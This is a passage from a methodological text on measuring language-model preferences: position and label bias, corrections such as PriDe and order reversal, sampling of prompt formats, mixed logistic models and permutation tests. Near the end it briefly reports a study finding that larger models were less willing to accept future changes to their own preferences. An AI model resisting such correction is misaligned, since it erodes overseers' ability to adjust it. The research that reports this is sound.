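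The table adds two stronger preferences with the same position term. The last column shows how often a model at temperature 0 would choose the preferred option across the two orders.

| Δ | Listed first | Listed second | Mean probability | Probability from mean log-odds | Share at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.971 | 0.076 | 0.523 | 0.622 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.631 | 0.881 | 50% |
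| 4 | 0.999 | 0.731 | 0.865 | 0.982 | 100% |

At temperature 0, preferences weaker than the order effect all look identical, and the data don't show which option the model prefers. Asking more times doesn't help, so a researcher who wants to measure preference strength needs token probabilities or samples at a higher temperature.

The same method works for more than two options. The researcher averages each option's log-probability over a full rotation and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. If each letter adds a fixed amount to the score of the option it labels, every option receives the same total from the letters, and this total cancels in the rescaling.

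Log-odds are harder to estimate from samples. If a model chooses an option with probability 0.971, all 20 repeats will give that answer 55% of the time, making the estimated log-odds infinite. A common fix is to add half an answer to each option's count, so that 20 to 0 becomes 20.5 to 0.5 and the log-odds become 3.7. With many such questions, it is better to fit one statistical model to all the answers.

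Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, compared three ways of combining results from four option orders: the mean probability, the mean log-probability and a majority vote. They tested two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B, on 1,200 exam and common-sense questions each. The methods had almost the same accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which option ranks first. When measuring preferences, their strength matters too, so this result doesn't justify averaging probabilities.

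Khan and colleagues also tested how much order still mattered after averaging. They averaged the answers over rotations of each list, did the same for the reversed list, and compared the two averages. For the unmodified models, averaging probabilities over four orders cut disagreement from 42% to 19% in the smaller model and from 28% to 15% in the larger one. Averaging log-probabilities left the least disagreement in all eight settings where the models still performed above chance.

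The additive model predicts no disagreement for log-probabilities, but the rate was 27% in the smaller language model, which was compressed to four bits per weight. In that model, at least, order must have effects beyond a fixed preference for certain letters. These may include effects of neighbouring options, which rotation doesn't balance.

### Estimating the bias and removing it

A researcher who can't afford several orders for every question can measure the bias on a few questions and subtract it from the rest. Zheng and colleagues call their version PriDe, for "debiasing with prior estimation". It treats the probability of each letter as the product of a prior, which is how much the model favours that letter whatever it labels, and a belief about the content. It assumes that the belief doesn't change with the order and that the prior doesn't depend on the arrangement of the options.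 The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a small sample of questions, for example 5%, and ask each one in every rotation.
2. For each sampled question, average the log-probability of each letter over the rotations. Every content has appeared once under every letter, so the content adds the same amount to each average. Rescaling the averages to probabilities gives the prior for that question.
3. Average these priors over the sampled questions.
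4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale.

In the earlier case, with δ = 3, the estimated prior is 0.953 for A and 0.047 for B. If the preferred option is A, the model gives it a probability of 0.971. Dividing by the prior gives 0.971/0.953 = 1.019 for A and 0.029/0.047 = 0.618 for B, and rescaling gives 0.622 for A, which is the correct preference, obtained from one prompt.

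With a sample of 5%, the method averages 1.15 prompts per question for four options and 1.45 for ten. It doesn't require correct answers, so it also works for preferences. Zheng and colleagues found that priors from one subject worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't return probabilities, so they had to sample 100 answers per prompt.

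The main risk is that the bias differs between questions, as it did in the portfolio study. If δ is 2 for one question and the correction assumes 3, a preference of 0.5 becomes −0.5, which reverses the choice.

A second correction asks every question in one order and its reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities for each content. With two options, this is the same as adding the log-odds, so it cancels the position term exactly. With four, an option labelled A in one prompt is D in the other, and B changes places with C. Ok and colleagues worked out which biases this removes:

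| Bias added to the log scores of A, B, C, D | Average over the order and its reverse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, −1, −3 (steady decline) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Cancels |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 (alternating) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Cancels |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 (outer over inner) | 1, −1, −1, 1 | Remains in full |
| 3, −1, −1, −1 (A only) | 1, −1, −1, 1 | Becomes an advantage for both outer options |

Adding biases of known shape to the models' scores confirmed this. About half of the spread between letters in the models' existing biases remained after the reversal.

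A third approach fits Davidson and Beaver's extension of the Bradley–Terry model to all the choices at once. With u as an option's score, the log-odds of choosing the first option are

u_first − u_second + δ

The researcher sets one option's score to zero, since only differences between scores matter, and finds the other scores and the δ that make the recorded choices most likely. This is a logistic regression with δ as the constant, much like the one Buchanan and Foster used for portfolios.

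With two options, this gives the same result as the plain swap. When there are many, the estimate combines information from all the comparisons, so even pairs shown in only one order contribute to it, as long as the full set of orders still makes it possible to separate the effect of position from preference.

Fitting a position term requires only recorded choices, so it works with closed models. At temperature 0, however, a model that follows the formula exactly always picks the option the formula favors, so the fit keeps improving as the scores grow and there is no finite best estimate. Using a single δ also assumes that the position term is the same for every pair. A researcher can check this by fitting separate terms for different types of question, if each type has enough comparisons in both orders.

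### Two parts of a bias score

To compare corrections, researchers often use a single score for how unevenly the answers fall on the letters. Ok and colleagues show that one such score combines two different things. They call it the pooled standard deviation, and calculate it from the share of all answers that each letter receives. If every option appears equally often in every position, then

pooled standard deviation = flip rate × positional skew

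The flip rate here counts a question if the chosen content changes anywhere across the orders tested. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among those questions only. The identity holds because questions with stable answers can't make the letter shares uneven. When a model always chooses the same content, it uses each letter equally often as that content moves through the list.

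Two constructed models show how the same score can arise in different ways. Each answers ten four-option questions in four rotations, giving 40 answers.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Answers to these questions on A, B, C, D | 16, 0, 0, 0 | 20, 4, 4, 4 |
| Answers to the stable questions on A, B, C, D | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| All answers on A, B, C, D | 22, 6, 6, 6 | 22, 6, 6, 6 |
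| Flip rate × skew | 0.4 × 0.433 = 0.173 | 0.8 × 0.217 = 0.173 |

Both models have the same letter totals and score, but order affects twice as many questions in Model 2. The calculation doesn't require questions to have correct answers, so it applies unchanged to preference questions.

With two options, the flip rate is the share of pairs for which the model picks the same position in both orders. The skew reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the model picks the same position every time. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, from the documentation of the pairwiseLLM software package, reports a 2025 experiment in which models chose the better of two writing samples. Each model judged all 190 pairs of 20 samples in both orders. The package no longer includes the individual verdicts, but the counts can be calculated from the published percentages if all replies were valid. The table uses the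 results for the first of five prompt templates.

| Model | Flip rate | First both times | Second both times | Skew | Pooled standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5% | 11 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.6% | 0 | 22 | 0.50 | 0.058 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 0 | 31 | 0.50 | 0.082 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.3% | 30 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3 235B | 17.9% | 1 | 33 | 0.47 | 0.084 |

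The two Claude models flipped almost equally often, but their pooled scores differ by a factor of eleven. Sonnet's flips went in both directions, as would be expected from noise, while all of Opus's flips favored the second position.

The original analysis treated all 380 verdicts as independent and gave a p-value of 0.027 for Opus. pairwiseLLM now uses a paired test, which compares only the pairs that flipped. If both directions were equally likely, a split as extreme as 22 to 0 would occur about once in two million tries. The true probability is higher because the pairs share writing samples, but the evidence is still much stronger than the original test suggested.

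### Which correction reduces which part

Ok and colleagues measured both parts in 41 open-weight models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options per question. The models answered without reasoning, and the researchers counted the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer.

The flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95, while the correlation for skew was only −0.33. Flips were most common when the two leading options had similar probabilities, as the flip condition predicts. This also held among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so the pattern doesn't depend on the model answering correctly. The skew followed the letter prior estimated by PriDe. When a question flipped, the answers tended to land on the letters the model favoured.

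The researchers then applied the corrections to questions with at least four options. The first two columns of the table show the average changes, converted from a logarithmic scale to percentages. The accuracy gap is the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy when all correct answers are placed under each letter in turn.

| Correction | Flip rate | Skew | Accuracy gap between letters | Accuracy | Same wrong answer in every rotation |
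|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order × reverse | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then order × reverse | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe did about as well as the reversal product on the accuracy gap, but it left the flip rate unchanged. With PriDe, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. PriDe mainly changed where the flipping answers landed. One reason is that it corrects each prompt separately with the same average prior, and nothing in the procedure makes the answers from different orders agree.

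With the reversal product, 15.9% of questions stopped flipping and only 0.9% started. Without correction, the order of the options decided which of two models scored higher in 15.4% of cases. The reversal product lowered this to 10.6%, but PriDe didn't reduce it.

When the reversal product stopped the model's answer to a question from flipping, the stable answer was wrong 39% of the time. In nine out of ten of these wrong cases, the stable answer was the option the model had already chosen most often across the orders.

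A lower flip rate can also be misleading for preference questions, which have no wrong option. A majority vote over a fixed set of orders gives the same result however the researcher presents the question, so its flip rate is zero by construction. If a model always picks the first option, a full rotation gives every option one vote. The tie-breaking rule then determines the recorded "preference", which looks perfectly stable. A study that aggregates orders should therefore also report the flip rate of the individual answers before aggregation.

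Combining corrections can reduce flips when there are many options. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Navin Kumar R, 2026) describes a system, AnyJev, that divides out a label prior and averages log-probabilities over all rotations. On tasks with 20 options, it lowered the flip rate from 0.33 to between 0.14 and 0.18, but needed 20 passes per question. In the paper's own tests of Laya, a small model that returns one probability per option, averaging over ten orders produced no clear gain in accuracy. Training worked better against flips. Across 24 random orders, the released version flipped on 31% of questions, and a version trained on shuffled options flipped on 11%. A layout that processes the options in parallel eliminated flips.

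Some current closed models may have little order bias left to correct on exam questions. Ok and colleagues gave three of them 535 MMLU questions with the options in four rotated orders, and asked the first order twice. GPT-6.1-sol changed its answer on 1.7% of questions when the prompt was the same and on 1.6% when the order changed. The figures were 6.2% and 6.7% for GPT-5.6-terra, and 16.8% and 21.0% for GPT-6-luna, the only model with a clear difference. For the first two, averaging over four orders would mostly reduce ordinary noise, as four repeats of the same order would. MMLU questions have correct answers that strong models usually know, so a preference study needs to repeat this check on its own questions.

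## Randomizing formats and testing for a real preference shift

Two options have only two orders, so a researcher can ask every question in both. But a researcher can't test every layout, because separators, brackets, capitals and line breaks combine into thousands of versions of the same prompt. They can instead sample formats at random and treat the choice of format as a source of uncertainty, as a pollster does with the choice of respondents. Sampling formats matters most in studies that compare two wordings of a question to test whether the model's preference has changed.

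### Drawing the sample

The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the set of formats. The researcher lists features of the layout that carry no meaning and the values each may take. For the portfolio question, three ways to mark a label, three separators between return and risk, two styles of capitals and two kinds of spacing give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 formats.
2. Check that each format yields readable answers. A pilot of perhaps 50 prompts per format, spread over both orders and both wordings, will expose formats that often produce refusals or replies the software can't read.
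3. Draw some of the formats at random, for example eight of the 36, before looking at which options the model chooses.
4. Use the same formats in every condition. If a question appears in a certain format under the original wording, it also appears in that format under the new wording, with the options in both orders each time.
5. Keep format in the analysis. The researcher calculates the change in preference separately for each format and uses the spread of these changes to judge how uncertain the average is.

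The formats must all measure the same thing. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires variants of a prompt to share the same task, inserted content, form of answer, amount of reasoning and scoring method. By this standard, a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning is a separate condition, not another format.

The readability check comes first because unfinished replies can inflate the measured effect of the prompt. Messing tested three models on MMLU questions under four versions of the prompt, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies hit the length limit before giving an answer. Messing excluded that version and found that the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Including it and counting the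 unfinished replies as wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) similarly leaves one of five prompt variants out of its measure of spread because, on one benchmark, the variant's effect came from the scoring software. Such exclusions are reasonable if the researcher sets the rule in advance and applies it regardless of what the model chose. When comparing two wordings, the researcher has to drop a format from both if it fails under either one.

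### Eight formats and one

Suppose option x's share of a model's choices is 0.72 under one wording and 0.58 under another, a shift of 0.14. Under either wording, the share varies between formats with a standard deviation of 0.12. The table shows the standard error of the shift, which is its typical error from the choice of formats, ignoring sampling noise.

| Design | Calculation | Standard error |
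|---|---|---|
| One format per wording, drawn separately | √(0.12² + 0.12²) | 0.17 |
| Eight formats per wording, drawn separately | 0.17/√8 | 0.06 |
| Eight formats shared by both wordings | 0.06/√8 | 0.021 |

With one separately drawn format per wording, the error is larger than the shift. With eight, the shift is a little over twice the error, and using the same eight formats for both wordings makes it almost seven times the error. Sharing the formats helps because a format that raises the share of x under one wording tends to raise it under the other, and this common part cancels in the subtraction. The remaining differences between wordings vary across formats with a standard deviation of 0.06 in this example. This implies a correlation of 0.875 between the format effects under the two wordings, and if the correlation were zero, sharing the formats would not reduce the error.

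Many studies use one format for both wordings. The standard error is then 0.06, the same as with eight formats drawn separately for each wording. But a researcher can't estimate that standard error from one format, because estimating the variation between formats takes at least two.

Collecting more answers to the same prompts reduces only the sampling noise. With one separately drawn format per wording, the full standard error is 0.18 with 100 answers per prompt and 0.17 with 10,000. A researcher who ignored format would calculate about 0.07 and 0.007 from the same data, so the result would look ten times as precise even though the real error had barely changed. It is better to spread the answers across several formats and use the same formats for every wording. With 800 answers per wording, one separately drawn format for each wording gives a standard error of 0.17, while eight shared formats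 with 100 answers per wording in each give 0.03.

Messing's formula covers the general case. In simplified form, for one model at one temperature, the variance of an average over N questions, V formats and R repeats is

σ²_question/N + σ²_format/V + σ²_question×format/(NV) + σ²_sampling/(NVR)

The second term is a format's effect on all questions alike, and only more formats can reduce it. The third is a format's effect on particular questions, which averages out over questions as well as formats. For a comparison of two wordings, the same formula applies to the differences between them.

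Messing demonstrated the consequence on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of model answers. The study used three language models as judges, with five prompts, and took the average over all of them as the target. An ordinary 95% confidence interval from one judge and one prompt contained the target about as often as it should with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the interval had narrowed around the result of that one combination.

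A researcher can avoid this uncertainty by limiting the claim to the eight formats used. Variation between formats then does not add to the error, but the result may not hold for other formats.

### Multi-prompt evaluation

The idea of averaging over prompts comes from research on benchmarks. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote most of the alternative instructions, usually more than 175 per task. The choice of instruction made a statistically significant difference in 21 of 25 tasks with machine-written instructions. On one task, T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's performance by 28% on average and raised a larger version's by 46%.

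Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that the right way to summarize a model's scores across instructions depends on how the summary will be used. Someone building a product can choose the best instruction for each model, so the highest score is relevant, while a developer who wants to know how robust a model is needs the average or the spread. Preference measurement has no equivalent of the highest score, so only the average and the spread apply.

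Running every question under every prompt is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduced the cost by testing a small part of the grid of prompts and questions and predicting the rest. Their method, PromptEval, gives every prompt i a parameter θᵢ and every question j a difficulty βⱼ, and assumes

log-odds of a correct answer = θᵢ − βⱼ

The method chooses each test by pairing one of the least-tested prompts with the least-tested question not yet run with that prompt. On MMLU, it estimated the distribution of accuracy over 100 prompts using only as many tests as running two prompts in full would take. The distribution includes the median and the extremes. For example, the 5% quantile describes the accuracy that a user with little skill in writing prompts might get.

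The same equation could describe the probability of choosing x instead of the probability of being correct. But it assumes that a format moves every question in the same direction. If a format makes the model more cautious about investments but less cautious about medical treatments, a single θ per format can't represent that. A preference study would also have to test each selected combination under both wordings and in both orders, which reduces the savings.

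### How much of the variance comes from the prompt

Format effects and sampling noise can look alike when a researcher runs each prompt only once. Suppose a model chooses x in all ten formats of one question and in five of ten formats of another. If x is coded as 1 and the other option as 0, the total variance is 0.1875, with 0.0625 between the questions and 0.125 within them. Format therefore seems to account for two thirds of the variance. But a model that ignores format and answers the second question at random would produce similar data. Running each prompt several times distinguishes the two cases.

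In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions with typing errors, extra spaces, quotation marks, personas and rewordings. They then split the variance in correctness into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions made up about half of the variance for most open-weight models, and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They ran each prompt only once, so they describe these shares as upper limits on the effect of the prompt.

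These shares don't contradict the 2.7% that Messing found for MMLU, because the two studies measure different things. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of single answers, whereas Messing split the variance of an average over 200 questions, where changes in opposite directions cancel. The typing errors and stray quotation marks in Romanou and colleagues' study are also a harsher test than Messing's four careful versions of an instruction. For preferences, single-answer variance matters for transitivity tests, while variance in the average matters for overall shares, such as the share of risky choices.

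Sampling noise can be large. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of output variance in creative tasks to differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt, and warns that a single run can make noise look like an effect of the prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance between questions from the variance between repeated answers. It applies the same split to the difference between two models on the same questions. A comparison of two wordings of the same questions is paired in the same way.

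*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of order from sampling noise. Ten recent models rated the sentiment of 200 film reviews from 1 to 5, then rated them again with the scale reversed so that 1 meant very positive. Each model also received the original prompt a second time, which gave a measure of sampling noise. The table shows results for four of the models at temperature 0.7.

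| Model | Ratings changed on repetition | Ratings changed on reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.0% | 21.0% |

In six of the ten models, including Sonnet and GPT-5.4, reversing the scale changed significantly more ratings than repetition did. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the same five-point gap as GPT-5.4, but its ratings were noisier, so the gap is harder to detect with 200 reviews. Reversal changes the meaning of each number as well as the order of the scale, so the test can't show that position alone caused the effect.

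For subjective choices, the most direct evidence comes from Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*. They had five models choose between two names, two numbers or two invented cities. Each test used 200 pairs in both orders under 50 wordings of the question, for a total of 20,000 comparisons. For each wording, they calculated how often the model favoured the option with a given feature, such as the larger number or the name that begins with a vowel. With 400 comparisons per wording, chance would make these shares vary by roughly 2.5 percentage points. All 21 distributions of shares they tested were significantly wider than that. Several preferences changed in strength with the wording, and some also changed direction.

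### A model that separates the shift from the artifacts

Even with sampled formats and balanced order, a difference in shares may not reflect a change in preference. The shares in the constructed example, 0.72 and 0.58, can arise from a change in position bias alone. A model with a preference strength of 0.94 and no position term chooses x 72% of the time in either order. If the new wording adds a position term of 2.4 without changing the preference, the model chooses x 97% of the time when x is first and 19% when it is second, an average of 58%. If this happens in every format, adding formats makes the researcher more confident of a preference shift that didn't happen.

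A mixed logistic model avoids this error by working in log-odds and giving position and label terms of their own. It predicts whether the model picks the option listed first:

log-odds(first) = δ_pos + δ_lab·L + Δ·C + W·(γ_pos + γ_lab·L + γ_con·C) + a_f + b_f·C + c_f·C·W

C is 1 if x is listed first and −1 if it is listed second. L is 1 if the first option carries the label A and −1 if it carries B. W is 0 for the original wording and 1 for the new one, and f stands for the format.

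| Term | Meaning | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Preference for x under the original wording | Preference |
| δ_pos, δ_lab | Pull of the first position and of the label A | Artifact |
| γ_con | Wording by content: change in the preference for x | Substantive preference shift |
| γ_pos | Wording by position: change in the pull of the first position | Artifact |
| γ_lab | Wording by label: change in the pull of the label A | Artifact |
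| a_f, b_f, c_f | How far one format departs from the average in order effect, preference and shift | Variation between formats |

If the shares of 0.72 and 0.58 come from a change in position bias, γ_con is zero and γ_pos is 2.4. If they come from a change in preference with no order effect, γ_con is −0.62, the log-odds of 0.58 minus the log-odds of 0.72.

The model is called mixed because it combines fixed coefficients with terms that vary at random. It treats a_f, b_f and c_f as draws from distributions centred on zero and estimates the width of each distribution. In a study with many questions, each question also needs three such terms. It is easy to forget c_f, but leaving it out assumes that the shift is equally large in every format. The standard error then shrinks as the number of answers grows, so omitting c_f leads to the same mistake as collecting more answers from one format.

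When the first option always carries the label A, L is always 1. The data then determine only the sum of γ_pos and γ_lab, but γ_con can still be estimated. Like the regression with a single position term, this one fails on choices recorded at temperature 0, but a researcher with access to the logits can fit the same equation to the difference between them.

Published studies have estimated parts of this model. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had language models write multiple-choice questions and fitted a mixed logistic regression to whether they put the correct answer first. Removing the option labels raised the log-odds of the correct answer being first by 0.565 (standard error 0.032). The regression gave each question and language model its own baseline but, as described, assumed that removing the labels had the same effect on all of them, so the standard error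 may be too small if the effect varies between language models.

*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) estimates a separate coefficient for each feature of a format. For models answering questions about images, it estimates that uppercase labels raised accuracy by 6 percentage points over lowercase ones, and that numbers raised it by 5. Separate coefficients help researchers see which features matter. They also make the results easier to apply to a format outside the sample, as long as the features' effects simply add.

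There is good evidence that wording can change position and label bias. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 which of two sets of items was more similar to a reference set. They varied order and labels separately, and also varied the wording.

| Question | Picks the option listed first | Picks the option labelled B over C |
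|---|---|---|
| Which set is closer? | 70% | 80% |
| Which set is farther? | 56% | 69% |

The changes in these two columns correspond to γ_pos and γ_lab. If the options stay in a fixed order, reversing the question can make a constant position bias look like a complete reversal of judgment. A model that always picks the first option would seem to judge the first set closer under one wording and farther under the other. To avoid this, the researcher should code each answer by the set it implies is closer and test each wording in both orders.

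Averaging over all combinations of order and label removed both biases from the overall results. In a follow-up experiment, telling GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 that order and labels were random did not reduce either bias. Blumer and colleagues found that wording also affected which option newer models chose. Questions phrased as commands seemed to push models towards the first option, while questions with a remark in parentheses may have pushed them towards the second when the options were words.

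A change in sharpness is harder to classify. If a new wording doubles both Δ and the position term, the model may have become more decisive about everything rather than developed a stronger preference for x. The choice model in *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) includes both a sharpness parameter and position terms for each language model. A preference study could estimate sharpness separately for each wording if it also compared other options to check whether their log-odds grew by the same factor.

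### A permutation test

Researchers who don't want to fit a mixed model can use a permutation test, which requires only that both wordings share the same formats:

1. For each format and wording, average the log-odds of choosing x over the two orders.
2. Subtract the result for the original wording from the result for the new one. This gives one difference per format.
3. Calculate the average difference.
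4. Recalculate the average for every possible way of reversing the signs of the differences. With eight formats, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways, including leaving them as they are.
5. Find the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one. This is the p-value.

The logic is that, without a shift, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. In the constructed example, the eight formats might show falls of 5, 8, 11, 13, 15, 17, 20 and 23 percentage points, which average 14 and have a standard deviation of 6. All have the same sign, so only the real arrangement and its exact opposite give an average this far from zero, and p = 2/256, or 0.008. If the format with the smallest fall showed a rise of 5 points instead, p would be 4/256, or 0.016. (These are differences in shares, to match the example. The log-odds in step 1 prevent a change in position bias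 from passing as a shift.)

With five formats, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, so the test cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05. It needs at least six formats, which lower the smallest possible p-value to 2/64, or 0.03.

The test must reverse whole formats rather than single answers, because all answers in one format share its peculiarities. Shuffling 800 answers individually would treat them as 800 independent pieces of evidence. Blumer and colleagues applied the same principle to questions by counting each pair as a single observation in their significance tests, although it produced up to 100 comparisons. Even this slightly overstates the amount of independent evidence, because every name or number appeared in two pairs.

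A test over formats can support the claim that a shift holds for other formats from the same set, but only for the questions used. To test whether the shift extends to other questions, the researcher can average each question's difference over formats and apply the same procedure to those averages.

### How format sampling can fail

A format can change what the question means. One of the 50 wordings used by Blumer and colleagues asked which of the two options the model "would put first". Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the name or city that came first alphabetically, which is a sensible reply to a question about sorting. A language model had produced this wording when asked to paraphrase "Which of these two names do you prefer?", and an automatic procedure would not flag it. When Mizrahi and colleagues checked their machine-written instructions by hand, they rejected 10% for one benchmark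 and about 16% for another.

Romanou and colleagues counted a change as harmless if it left the correct answer the same and removed no information needed to find it. In checks by a judging model and human annotators, 99.8% of cases passed. Preference questions have no correct answer to check against, so someone has to read each version and judge whether a competent reader would have a reason to choose differently. Changes to punctuation and spacing usually pass. Choi and colleagues treat a fully reworded judging prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test.

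A handful of formats gives a poor estimate of the variation between them. If eight formats show a standard deviation of 0.12, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from 0.08 to 0.24, assuming a normal distribution. If three formats show the same standard deviation, the interval starts at 0.06 and its upper limit is too high to be useful. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three kinds of prompt, one of which asks for step-by-step reasoning, as a sample from all the strategies in common use. Three are too few to represent that range, and by Messing's standard they are different conditions rather than interchangeable versions of the same condition.

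Choosing a format after seeing the results can create an effect where none exists. The highest of eight normally distributed values lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above their mean. In the constructed example, a researcher who tried eight formats under the second wording and reported the one most favourable to x would raise its share from 0.58 to about 0.75, which would more than cancel the real shift of 0.14. Messing cites a study by Baumann and colleagues in which deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the sign of 68% of statistically significant effects in text-annotation research.

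Honest researchers can make the same mistake by looking for the format that "works best". Mehta's *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt often changes from one evaluation to the next, especially when the evaluations are small. The most successful format came first in only 12 of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark tested. Publishing the list of formats, the random draw and the exclusion rule before the main run removes most of the freedom to choose a format after seeing the results.

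Even when the average shift is clearly different from zero, the preference can move the other way in some formats. Suppose the average fall is still 14 points, but the shift varies across formats with a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 6. With 50 shared formats, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the average fall is about five times its standard error. If the shifts are normally distributed, the preference for x still rises in about 24% of formats, compared with about 1% when the standard deviation is 6.

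The researcher should therefore report both the average shift and the share of formats that shift in the same direction. If the exceptions share a feature, such as a line break between the options, the statistical model needs a separate wording-by-content term for that feature. If they don't, the researcher should report that the new wording lowers the preference for x in most formats and raises it in some.

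## Whether an order-dependent answer shows indifference or a distorted preference

When a model's choice changes with the order of the options, it may have no preference and pick by position only because the prompt demands an answer, in which case the flip is harmless. But if the model does prefer one option, the order has made it choose the one it ranks lower. Two papers from 2025 defend these opposite readings. *Utility Engineering* treats flips as indifference, while *Fragile Preferences* treats many of them as distortions of a real preference.

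### The case for indifference

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They presented two events at a time as Option A and Option B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and required an answer of only a letter. They sampled ten answers in each order at temperature 1 and recorded how many of the 20 favoured each event. The 500 events form 124,750 pairs, of which they queried 8,965, concentrating on events with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

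They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each event x varies at random around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x with probability 84%. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this one gives each option its own variance, so it can represent choices that are steady for some events and erratic for others.

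Across 23 models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for models with higher MMLU scores (correlation 0.76). Preference cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% of triples in the largest models. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues compare GPT-4o with a simulated model that answers A or B at random. The utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out choices and 50.3% of the random model's. The average share of answers for the favoured event, which they call confidence, was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the random model.

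The paper's best-known results build on these utilities. For example, the researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also found that larger models valued lotteries closer to the average utility of the possible prizes and were less willing to accept future changes to their own preferences. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and others released in 2024 or earlier.

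To check that the utilities did not depend on superficial details of the prompt, they varied capitals, punctuation, spacing and spelling, and replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue, 1 and 2, or X and Y. They also tried other phrasings, seven languages and long software logs placed before the question. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models for which they show these checks, the utilities from different versions of the prompt correlated strongly.

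Two versions can have highly correlated utilities and still differ on many choices. If utilities are normally distributed, two versions with a correlation of 0.95 rank 10% of pairs in opposite order, mostly pairs with similar utilities. The checks also compare utilities fitted after averaging over both orders, so they test whether the ranking stays the same under new labels, not whether the order effect does.

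Mazeika and colleagues discuss this order effect in an appendix, where they argue that models have learned to express indifference by always giving the same letter. They offer three pieces of evidence. On pairs with less than 70% confidence, GPT-4o tended to answer A in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Across many models, utilities predicted held-out choices much better when the researchers averaged over both orders. Finally, GPT-4o gave the following answers when choosing between a car and a sum of money.

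| Sum offered | Choice with the money as A | Choice with the car as A |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Car | Car |
| $3,000 | Money | Car |
| $10,000 | Money | Money |

GPT-4o answered A in both orders only when the sum was $3,000. With larger or smaller sums, it chose the same outcome regardless of order. The researchers conclude from this that GPT-4o has a meaningful preference about cars and money, and that it answers A when it is indifferent.

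### What a plain position bias predicts

A constant position term predicts the same three findings without any learned strategy. Low-confidence pairs would favour the same letter because the bias always pushes in the same direction and can override only weak preferences.

Averaging over both orders would also improve the fit. In the earlier case, preference strengths run evenly from −4 to 4 and δ is 1. At temperature 0, a model that sees each pair in one random order picks the option it ranks lower on 12.5% of questions, so even its true ranking can predict only 87.5% of its choices. With enough answers in both orders at temperature 1, the ranking can predict nearly all of the majority choices. This improvement would show that order effects cancel, but it wouldn't explain why the model has them.

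The car example also fits a position bias. Suppose GPT-4o values money logarithmically, would be indifferent between the car and $5,000, and has a position term of 1.2. In the table, its preference for money over the car is Δ = 2 ln(sum/5,000).

| Sum offered | Δ | Log-odds of money, listed first | Log-odds of money, listed second |
|---|---|---|---|
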